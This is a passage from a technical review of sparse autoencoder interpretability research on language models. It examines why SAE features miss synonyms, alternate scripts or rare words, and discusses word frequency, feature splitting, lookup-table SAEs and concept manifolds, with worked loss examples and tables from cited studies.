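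In *Beyond Token Scale*, published in September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues went further by training SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base vectors averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, instead of on vectors for individual tokens. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. In an SAE that reconstructed passage averages, 34.8 per cent of features were high-level, compared with 17.2 per cent in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The other 82.8 per cent of the ordinary SAE's features are not all tied to word form, since a feature with no recognisable theme also fails the test.

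A second test, which comes closer to synonyms, looked at backtracking, where a reasoner abandons one plan and tries another. The typical cue is "wait", but "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without that word, and "Please wait by the entrance" uses it in another sense. After the researchers removed such cues, the passage-level SAE still detected 66 per cent of the cases, while two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5 per cent. One of those two was a temporal SAE, so keeping features steady across neighbouring tokens did not stop it from depending on the cue words. Because the researchers removed the cues rather than replacing them with synonyms, we can't tell from this test whether a token-level feature that fires on "wait" would also fire on "hold on".

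### One sentence in two alphabets

Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other. A sentence means exactly the same thing in either script, but a model's tokeniser produces different tokens for its words.

In *One Language, Two Scripts* (March 2026), Karne compared 30 sentences across two scripts, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Overlap is again the number of shared features divided by the number active in either text. Across five Gemma 3 models, the average overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The overlap for the same sentence in the two scripts grew from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. With only 30 sentences, the difference between 0.58 and 0.54 is too small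 to prove much.

In June, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the comparison with 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4 per cent of the English ones and 29 per cent of the Serbian ones. The main results use SAEs with 16,384 features on all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The last column of the table converts each average overlap into the approximate share of one text's active features that are inactive in the other, assuming that both texts have the same number of active features.

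| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Features lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 | 16% |
| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 23% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 33% |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 44% |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 77% |

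Even when only the meaning stayed the same, the overlap was three times the baseline and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The same broad pattern appeared in smaller Gemma models and in a Llama model with different SAEs. Writing a sentence in another alphabet changed fewer features than rewording it in English, which suggests the choice of words matters more than the tokens that spell them.

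The Cyrillic version of a sentence averaged 45 tokens and the Latin version 39.5. Karne found only a weak correlation (−0.17) between the difference in token count and the overlap, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, and concludes that tokenisation does not drive the results. But the test shows only that pairs with a larger difference in token count don't overlap much less. The word tokens differ in every pair, and if that lowered the overlap by the same amount each time, the correlation would not show it. The reduction would be part of the 16 per cent loss, along with every other effect of the script.

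A more serious limit for anyone interested in synonyms is that both papers rely on features Karne read at the last token of each sentence. That token is probably a full stop in most cases, and therefore the same in both scripts, and by then the model has processed the whole sentence and can draw on its meaning. The main figures do not show whether a feature that fires on "srećan", Serbian for "happy", also fires on "срећан", the same word in Cyrillic. In the June study, script, wording and language kept the same order when Karne averaged over all tokens, but that method did not clearly separate the comparisons from their baselines.

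The second half of the June study covers single features rather than sets of features. Karne selected features with Neuronpedia labels that described content and that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the sentence. The table gives these miss rates as percentages.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
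|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian is about four times the rate for the English paraphrase. Karne treats this gap as an upper limit, because the selection favoured features that work well in English and Russian. It favoured neither Serbian script, so comparing the two is fairer. Features missed Cyrillic about as often as Latin at layer 16 (1.02 times) and 1.35 times as often at layer 53. For example, one feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

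The gap grows in deeper layers. If the only problem were that the model fails to put the Cyrillic pieces together, the gap should be widest in the early layers and shrink as the model combines the pieces into words. Karne suspects that deeper layers specialise in the forms most common in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is the rarest of the four. A feature's failure to fire also doesn't prove that the model has lost the meaning, since a more general feature may fire instead.

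The most relevant figures in this table for English synonyms are the miss rates for English paraphrases, which range from 7 to 15 per cent. Ordinary features probably miss more often, because every feature in the sample had already fired on both a sentence and its reworded Russian translation.

### Why romanised text gives a different result

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to Latin letters and compared the SAE features associated with each version. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and in Llama 3.2 1B it stayed low at every layer. The romanised versions also shared almost no features with English. Even removing the accent marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of features.

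Verma and colleagues' results differ from Karne's largely because of how they selected features. They kept only features that fire mainly on one language, which are the most likely to depend on its script. A feature that recognises Hindi by its Devanagari letters should not fire when the text is romanised. This selection would exclude features for happiness or sport, which fire in many languages. The material also differs, since Serbians use both of their scripts but, as Karne points out, a model rarely encounters romanised text of this kind.

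When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence, languages with distinctive scripts often kept an overlap above 0.7 in their selected features. These features therefore seem to depend more on which tokens occur than on how they form a sentence. *RomanLens* (2025) is a reason not to extend this result to meaning in general. It swapped activations between native and romanised inputs, layer by layer, and concluded that models represent concepts similarly in both scripts. These were the model's own activations, so two inputs may share a meaning there even when the language-specific SAE features active on them differ.

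### One token with two meanings

Every target word in Minegishi and colleagues' benchmark of words with several senses is a single token in GPT-2 small, so splitting plays no part in the results. The better separation of senses from about the sixth layer onward must therefore come from context. The researchers also looked at which next tokens each top feature makes more likely. For the "space" astronauts walk in, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for the "space" between teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

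The most active feature on a complete word can apparently concern longer words that begin with it. When "ball" appears in a sentence about a formal dance, its top feature favours "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues take "park" as a sign of the social meaning, but alongside the endings of "balloons" and "ballistics", it looks more like the end of "ballpark". Such a feature probably wouldn't fire on a near-synonym with a different spelling. The researchers acknowledge that the strongest feature sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning, which is a weakness of any test that looks at only one feature.

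### Which words and which layers

Splitting words into several tokens can explain very little for everyday English words. Karne's English sentences average 21.4 words and 26.3 tokens, and some of the additional tokens are presumably punctuation, so most of these words are single tokens in Gemma 3. If "happy" and "glad" are both single tokens, splitting can't be why a feature misses one of them. In the first layer, the feature may miss it simply because the two words are different tokens, and the model has added little to their starting vectors by then. A silent feature in that layer is therefore weak evidence about how the model treats their meaning.

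Tokenisation is more likely to explain a miss when the near-synonym is rare or formal. A tokeniser is more likely to split "inebriated" than "drunk", and an early-layer feature for drunkenness may then respond only at the last piece, or not at all if the model combines the pieces a few layers later. By the middle layers, the model has rebuilt most split words. Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 22.6 per cent of naturally split words from any layer of Llama 2, and a feature might miss such words at every depth. The share of words whose meaning is lost is probably smaller, because the test required the model to spell out each word exactly, and a model may represent a word's meaning without being able to do that.

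Word form matters again in late layers because the model is preparing to predict the next token. Near-synonyms can differ there even if each was a single token in the input, since different words may follow them, as "birthday" often follows "happy".

Splitting is also hard to separate from rarity, since tokenisers split the words that occur least often. A feature that fires on "drunk" may miss "inebriated" because the word is split or because it was too rare in the SAE's training data. Artificially splitting a common word could separate the two causes, because the word's frequency stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues used such splits to study the model's own vectors, as did Busigin and Pinter. The same splits could also show whether an SAE feature that fires on a whole word still fires on its last piece.

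## Does word frequency decide which synonyms a feature covers?

"Inebriated" is much rarer than "drunk", and that could keep a feature from covering it even if the tokeniser left it whole. But "frequency" can mean three different things here. Suppose someone makes these counts in a large body of text:

- The word "drunk" occurs 10,000 times and "inebriated" 100 times. This is word frequency.
- Drunkenness comes up 15,000 times, because people also write "tipsy" or "had one too many". This is concept frequency.
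- A feature labeled "drunkenness" is active on 9,000 tokens. This is firing frequency.

In this invented example, a rare word expresses a common concept. A feature that fires often may still not respond to the rare word, because all 9,000 firings could be on "drunk".

### The value of one spare feature

SAE training minimises the average loss over all tokens. If "drunk" occurs 100 times as often as "inebriated" and the reconstruction error is the same for each occurrence of either word, "drunk" adds 100 times as much to the total reconstruction error.

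Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature, and the existing features leave part of the vectors for "drunk" and "inebriated" unexplained. Each unexplained part has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.7. As in the earlier JumpReLU example, firing with score $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2 - 2.56$, so it helps only when $s$ is above 1.6. A feature that points along the unexplained part of "drunk" scores 2 on "drunk" but only 1.4 on "inebriated", so it fires only on "drunk". A feature that points halfway between the two parts scores 1.84 on both words, so it fires on both. The table shows how much each feature lowers the total loss.

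| Direction of the spare feature | Saving on 10,000 × "drunk" | Saving on 100 × "inebriated" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at "drunk" | 14,400 | 0 | 14,400 |
| Halfway between | 8,400 | 84 | 8,484 |
| Straight at "inebriated" | 0 | 144 | 144 |

The loss is lowest when the feature points at "drunk" and misses "inebriated". If each word occurred 5,050 times instead, a shared feature would be better, because the halfway feature would still reduce the loss by 8,484, while a feature for one word would reduce it by only 7,272. Even with the best possible compromise direction, a shared feature stops being better once "drunk" is about one and a half times as common as "inebriated".

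But frequency matters only if the two vectors are moderately similar. With a cosine similarity above 0.8, a feature that points exactly along the vector for "drunk" would also fire on "inebriated", no matter how rare that word was. Below 0.64, sharing a feature wouldn't be worthwhile even if the words were equally common. These limits depend on the invented numbers, and training a real dictionary adjusts thousands of features at once, but the example shows that rarity alone does not make a feature miss a word.

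Rarity can also slow learning. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that ordinary gradient descent learns a feature more slowly the less often it is active. They propose a rule that corrects each update for how often features are expected to be active, and they prove that it gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. On artificial data, their method recovered rare features with few misses or false alarms. On Gemma 2 2B, it detected concepts as well as Google's Gemma Scope SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. The method also replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best features, so that result can't be attributed to the learning rule alone. Longer training could fix slow learning, but it would not make the feature cover "inebriated"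 in the example above, because covering that word does not lower the loss.

Researchers who build artificial test data now assume that a feature's frequency affects how well an SAE learns it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates vectors from known features whose frequencies fall steeply from the most common to the rarest, as word frequencies do in ordinary text. It warns that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 features on data containing about 16,000, and assumes the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent.

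*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) offers more direct evidence, because it changed how the loss combines errors from different examples. SAEs trained to minimise the average error mainly learned frequent concepts. SAEs trained with a loss that gives extra weight to the largest errors covered a wider range of concepts, and some of their features specialised in rare ones.

### Features that rebuild common tokens

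In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue that the imbalance goes beyond rare words. They believe many SAE features mainly serve to reconstruct common tokens, for two reasons. First, a model's activation vector at one position is similar to the vector it would compute from the last few tokens alone. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation at every layer. Second, short token sequences are distributed very unevenly. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many of them are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence. An SAE can therefore lower its loss a great deal by nearly memorizing the most common sequences.

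Dooms and Wilhelm studied token frequency in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. In the three layers they plotted, more common single tokens had lower reconstruction error. More common sequences also activated fewer features, which suggests that the SAE stores them compactly. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs.

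These shares are far above the 0.12 per cent that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but that count covered only features tied to one complete word. Dooms and Wilhelm also counted features that respond to word fragments or to several different tokens. Their shares could include a feature that responds to both "drunk" and "inebriated", so they can't be used to estimate how many features would miss a synonym.

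Their remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the vector for the current token $t$ to its usual sum:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i \, d_i + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Before training, each table entry is based on the vector the model computes for the token with no text before it. The encoder works as before, so the table doesn't directly affect whether a feature fires, but it does change what training rewards. Once the table reconstructs the usual part of "drunk", a feature for that word alone reduces the training loss much less, so the dictionary's features can represent other information.

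The table helped in both models. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with a table reconstructed the vectors as well as SAEs without one, using about 25 per cent fewer active features. TopK SAEs also improved at every layer from 5 to 11, and they reached the same quality 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original vector. The table reduced this increase from 7.6 to 4.5 per cent at layer 12, from 8.1 to 5.5 per cent at layer 16 and from 15.5 to 12.1 per cent at layer 20. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, and computing limits kept the researchers from training them fully.

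Part of this gain may come from having a larger dictionary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 features. A fair comparison would give the ordinary SAE the same number of extra features.

Training SAEs alongside a table also changed their features. Fewer than 5 per cent of these features fired strongly on any single token presented alone. The researchers then scored 20 features from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning. With a table, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for the original design. The researchers caution that these scores are preliminary because the samples are small.

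Among the first 25 features of the TopK SAE with a table, three respond to groups of near-synonyms: "particular" and "specific"; "site" and "venue"; and "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that". This is consistent with the table making word-specific features less useful, but ordinary SAEs contain such groups too, and nobody counted how often they occur with and without the table.

No one appears to have repeated the lookup-table experiment on a larger model. The closest recent support comes from Wang and colleagues, who also argue that wording and formatting compete with meaning for the few features active on each token. They tested whether SAE features could match two passages from the same document when the passages shared few words. The best token-level SAE ranked the correct passage in its top five 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 77.0 per cent for an SAE trained to predict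 a neighbouring passage from its average vector. This result fits the idea that training on single tokens favours wording over meaning, but the researchers did not vary word frequency, so it cannot confirm that class imbalance is the cause.

### Which concepts get a feature of their own

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already linked frequency to which features a dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of concepts. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely passed, while "such as Richard Feynman" did not.

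Coverage improved with dictionary size, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet itself could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that a concept's frequency largely predicted whether it had its own feature. In each SAE, the chance of having one reached 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Based on the published shares of dead features, the three SAEs had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive features. A word that occurs once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably lack its own feature in the two smaller SAEs and have one in the largest.

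When the researchers adjusted for the number of alive features, the results for the three SAEs fell roughly on one S-shaped curve, with frequency on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features. The number needed may be higher. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which a dictionary can use many of its features for one concept that varies along several dimensions, and so learn far fewer concepts than it has features. It is still uncertain whether real SAEs behave this way.

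Templeton and colleagues measured frequency for this curve by searching for a concept's name with a space on either side, and they chose concepts that a single word can express without much ambiguity. Word frequency and concept frequency are therefore nearly the same for "helium" or "giraffe", but the word "inebriated" is much rarer than the concept of drunkenness. The curve suggests that a feature for drunkenness will exist and that one for "inebriated" will appear only in a larger dictionary, but it does not predict whether the drunkenness feature will fire on "inebriated".

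A combination of features can represent a word that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for drunkenness and formal language could together represent "inebriated", as long as both fire on it.

Frequency might matter because a rare word appears too seldom in the language model's training data for the model to represent it well, or too seldom in the SAE's. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these causes, because they trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to the model's own. A later experiment points to the SAE's data. In September 2024, Anthropic reported that even its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to biological weapons. The researchers added synthetic text on that subject to the SAE's training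 data and left the language model unchanged. Before the change, the most useful feature for recognising harmful biology prompts concerned dangerous or illegal items in general, whereas the most useful one afterwards concerned modifying pathogens. The model must already have contained the more specific information, and the SAE learned it when the topic became more common in its training data. Anthropic did not publish counts of the features before and after.

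The same method could be used to study synonyms. Someone could add many sentences with "inebriated" to an SAE's training data, keep the model unchanged, and check whether the drunkenness feature starts to fire on the word. If the loss argument is right, though, the word might get its own feature instead.

A case from image models also suggests that data can be too scarce for a feature to form. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature that responds to birds with purple underparts, but none of the four images that best matched the supposed feature showed such a bird. The researchers attribute this to the very small number of examples in the data. They looked at only one such failure and did not test their explanation by adding more images of these birds.

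### When the common word is the one missed

The loss argument seems to predict that a shared feature will cover common words and miss rare ones. But a very common word may have its own feature, and the shared feature may then skip that word through absorption while still covering its rarer synonyms.

Dooms and Wilhelm report that in the RES-JB SAEs, the most common tokens tend to have a feature to themselves, while less common tokens share features with others of similar meaning. They also examined the first 21 features of layer 8 by hand and classed nine as responding to a single token, such as "told" or "example", and four as responding to a collection of tokens. One of those four fires on "solved", "addressed" and "resolved", which are near-synonyms in a sentence about a problem. Another fires on "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", which have no obvious meaning in common, so tokens can share a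 feature without being similar.

The brain-science feature that often failed to fire near the word "brain" may be an example of a broader feature excluding a common word. But a word can have its own feature and still appear in passages that activate a broader one. Templeton and colleagues examined the sentence "I want to be alone right now" and found one feature for the word "alone" and another for the need or desire to be alone. The second feature's examples include "I need to be alone for a while" and "I just need space to think", which doesn't use the word. These examples are text excerpts, not tests on individual tokens, so they don't show that both features fire on "alone" itself.

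If both effects are at work, a shared feature should best cover synonyms of intermediate frequency. The most common synonym may have its own feature, and the rarest may be too rare to affect the shared feature's direction. The intermediate range would also depend on the size of the dictionary, since Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries have separate features for rarer words. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on groups of synonyms.

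### Why firing frequency is a poor test

Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how often a feature fires and its sensitivity. The account above is about the frequency of the words a feature might cover, which this correlation doesn't measure. Their test also rarely introduces new synonyms, so a drunkenness feature that misses "inebriated" could still score well on it.

The study's filters also removed features that fire less than about once in 133,000 tokens. In the smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues studied, a concept that occurred about once in a million tokens had an even chance of getting its own feature. The filters would remove a feature that fired only on a word that rare. The models differ, but both SAEs had about a million features, so the correlation is probably weak evidence about the range where frequency matters most.

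Even among the features that remained, a real effect could be hard to detect because most scores were high and all were imprecise. Effects could also cancel out if some features miss rare words and others miss common words that have their own features. The figure of −0.06 is good evidence against a simple rule that features that fire often are more reliable. To measure the effect of word frequency, researchers would have to compare common and rare words from the same group of near-synonyms, matched for vector similarity and number of tokens.

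## Why do larger dictionaries divide one meaning among several features?

In the earlier example, a dictionary with one spare feature used it for "drunk" and had none for "inebriated". With thousands of spare features, it could have a separate one for each word. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of a smaller dictionary's one broad feature. Someone who finds the feature for "drunk" and labels it "drunkenness" will find that it doesn't fire on "inebriated", even though another feature does.

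### From one feature to many

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same one-layer model. The smallest had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The largest had many base64 features, and the middle one had three. Of those three, one fired mainly on letters, another fired mainly on digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers worked out the third after noticing that it fired on "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Someone who had found only this feature and labeled it "base64" would have seen it often fail to fire on base64 strings.

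Features for Arabic script formed a family too. When the researchers plotted the decoder directions from all three dictionaries on a two-dimensional map, the base64 and Arabic features appeared as tight clusters, so features with related meanings point in similar directions.

Features for single tokens split in the same way. The small dictionary had a feature that fired on the token "P" wherever it began a word, as in "Pattern", while larger ones had many "P" features for different contexts. The small dictionary also had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the largest dictionary, one "the" feature raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", another that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third that of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

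In these examples, the dictionary has different features for the same word in different contexts. To separate near-synonyms, it would need different features for words with similar meanings. A large dictionary could make either division. It might have one feature for "happy to help" and "glad to help" and another for "happy childhood", so that "happy" and "glad" share a feature in the first context. Which division appears first as dictionaries grow should depend on which difference accounts for more of the variation in the activation vectors.

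### Why the loss favours separate features

Let the vector for "happy" be (1, 0.5) and the vector for "glad" be (1, −0.5). The first number represents what the words share, and the second represents how they differ. The table compares three ways to represent them, with a penalty λ of 0.64 for each active feature.

| Dictionary | Features needed | Active on each word | Squared error | Loss per word |
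|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature along (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| The shared feature plus one for each word's difference | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.28 |
| A separate feature for each word | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |

A person would probably find the second dictionary clearest, because it has one feature for happiness and two more for the nuances. But it has the highest loss here, and separate features have a lower loss than it does at any positive λ. They also have a lower loss than the shared feature alone, because they remove its error without activating more features. An L1 penalty favours separate features too, unless it is so large that the shared feature would not fire at all.

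A separate feature for "happy" has the unit-length direction (0.894, 0.447). It scores 1.118 on "happy" and 0.671 on "glad", so a JumpReLU cutoff of 0.8 keeps it from firing on "glad". A cutoff above 0.671 lowers the training loss because the feature for "glad" already reconstructs that word exactly, and a second active feature would add a squared error of 0.45 and another penalty. A ReLU SAE can get the same result without a threshold by tilting the encoder direction to (0.559, 1.118), which still gives "happy" a score of 1.118 but gives "glad" a score of 0.

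The decoder directions of the "happy" and "glad" features both lie mostly along the meaning the two words share, happiness, and no feature represents only happiness. The label "happiness" would therefore describe fairly well what either feature adds to the reconstruction, but not when that feature fires.

Splitting also uses up a place in the dictionary. If the two words together occur 10,000 times, replacing the shared feature with two separate ones lowers the total loss by 2,500. A feature for a new concept, with a vector of length 1 that nothing else explains, lowers it by 0.36 per occurrence, so the concept would have to occur about 7,000 times before it was a better use of the place. A dictionary may therefore split a common meaning before it learns a rarer one. Closer synonyms should split later because splitting them lowers the loss less. If the second numbers were 0.2 and −0.2, the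 reduction would be 400 instead of 2,500.

Training doesn't always find the dictionary with the lowest loss under this arithmetic. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs fitted to artificial data with known features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, yet none recovered the full set of features, and none merged features in the way theory predicts for the best solution. Real dictionaries may likewise divide "happy" and "glad" less neatly than in the table.

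### What the extra features contain

The extra features in a larger dictionary could split meanings that the smaller one already represented, or they could represent information that it lacked. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by "stitching", which means moving features from one SAE into another. The experiments used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features.

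For each feature in a larger SAE, the researchers found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, adding the feature to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they called the feature novel. Above 0.7, adding it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice, so the feature had to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active features, as we would expect from the two-vector example. A separate feature for "happy" has a similarity of 0.894 with the shared direction, so it would count as a replacement.

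In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 features (43 per cent) were novel compared with an SAE with 768. Between two SAEs of the same size, only about 6 per cent fell below the similarity threshold for novelty, so differences between training runs can't explain most of the novel features. One of them fired on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. Larger dictionaries therefore gain information, but more than half of the larger SAE's features resembled ones the smaller SAE already had.

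Some features in the larger dictionary resembled several features in the smaller one at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, even though they add no information. Bricken and colleagues had already seen features both split and merge as dictionaries grew, so the features did not form a simple tree.

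Similarly, a larger dictionary could use a single feature for "inebriated" instead of one feature for drunkenness and another for formal language. Neither of those two features would then need to fire.

To see whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby broke down into sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A feature that seems to represent only meaning can therefore also depend partly on spelling, which near-synonyms rarely share.

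The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and had it choose that feature's description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be noise or finer distinctions that the parts don't capture. The study also covered only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of features, where features should be split the most.

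### Which differences the features follow

Near-synonyms can differ in strength, register and collocation, among other things, and a narrow feature could also follow grammar or topic. Published examples cover some of these better than others. The "the" features clearly follow topic. The best examples for strength and grammar come from Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who in 2024 looked for groups of features that often fire on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

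One group of features in a middle layer of Gemma fires on "of" in phrases about amounts. A central feature is active in every case, and others are active for "one of", "some of" and "all of". "Many of" and "almost all of" activate a mixture of these features. The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature on "many of", and weaker on "almost all of". Several features represent "many of" together, so a reader who looked only for a feature with that label might conclude that the SAE had missed the phrase.

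Another SAE on the same layer, with about 22 active features per token instead of 80, had a similar group with sharper categories and apparently less mixing. In both models, features also fired together less often as the dictionary grew. Both findings fit the account of coloured shapes, in which an SAE tends to learn one feature per combination when few features can be active at once or when many are available. Clarke and colleagues did not search exhaustively for these groups, so we can't tell how many concepts a typical dictionary represents this way.

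In GPT-2 small, one group of features separates uses of "how". One feature responds to questions such as "How did you guys meet?" and another to degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Several are active at once on "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Some groups in the first layer separate British "-ise" from American "-ize" spellings, and singular from plural names for citizens of a country.

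A feature's role in such a group can be hard to see from its own examples. In one first-layer group, seven features each fire on a different day of the week. An eighth fires together with each of them when the day's token has no space before it, so it seems to mark the missing space. Examined alone, it looks like another feature for Tuesday.

None of these cases involves register or compares two synonyms. The closest evidence for collocation is again the set of "the" features, which make different nouns more likely. This difference in predictions also shows that the model uses the distinction. Even a split that looks arbitrary can affect predictions. The base64 feature for digits makes another digit less likely to come next. The tokeniser usually joins two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit is evidence that the next token is something else.

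A separate feature for "happy" would pass the same test if it made "birthday" more likely and the feature for "glad" did not. This is easy to check in a one-layer model, where features affect the output almost directly. In a deeper model, the difference may affect only a later layer. Passing the test doesn't mean the two words need separate features, because a shared happiness feature and a second one for "birthday" could together produce the same prediction.

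### When a meaning has no natural boundaries

Many near-synonyms differ by degree. "Chilly", "cold" and "freezing" cover neighbouring parts of one scale. If a model places them along a curve, there is no obvious point where one feature should end and another begin. Several features may then divide the curve among them, each responding to one section.

In a simplified case, all the vectors have length 1 and lie on a circle, and a feature points at 0 degrees with a cutoff of 0.8, so it fires on anything within about 37 degrees. A word at 30 degrees scores 0.87 and activates it, while a near-synonym at 50 degrees scores 0.64 and doesn't, even though the two have a cosine similarity of 0.94. A word at −30 degrees also activates the feature, although its similarity to the first word is only 0.5. Cutoffs like this may also contribute to the lower sensitivity of wider dictionaries, because a language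 model writes new examples without information about exactly where the boundary lies.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks for such patches in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface on which nearby points have similar meanings. The researchers wrote template sentences that varied one quantity, such as a date, a temperature or a colour, and found that the model's vectors formed smooth shapes. Moving a vector gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

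They then trained five types of SAE on the vectors. Ideally, a few features would be active for every value of the quantity, and their strengths would show where on the curve a vector lay. None of the SAEs did this. The SAEs needed many more features than the shapes had dimensions, and individual features fired on limited stretches of the curve, with a good deal of overlap. When the quantity was the year, most SAEs had some features that responded to a particular last digit, and so fired once every ten years, and others that responded to a particular decade. A feature labeled "dates in the 1990s" might therefore respond to only some of those years.

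Features that cover the same meaning can also be hard to find. The researchers took the three best features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to sort them by concept. Comparing decoder directions did not recover the groups, but measuring which features fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. Nine features are a small sample, but the result raises a doubt about stitching, which relies on similar decoder directions. Some of the features that Leask and colleagues counted as novel might cover new parts of a familiar meaning, since adding such features to a smaller SAE would also reduce its error.

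In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used an autoencoder whose features are quadratic functions, which can describe some curved shapes directly. One group of features arranges nuances of "new" in a triangle, and another places conjunctions such as "because" and "although" along a straight line. The plots show selected examples, but they suggest that ordinary vocabulary can vary continuously, as dates and temperatures do.

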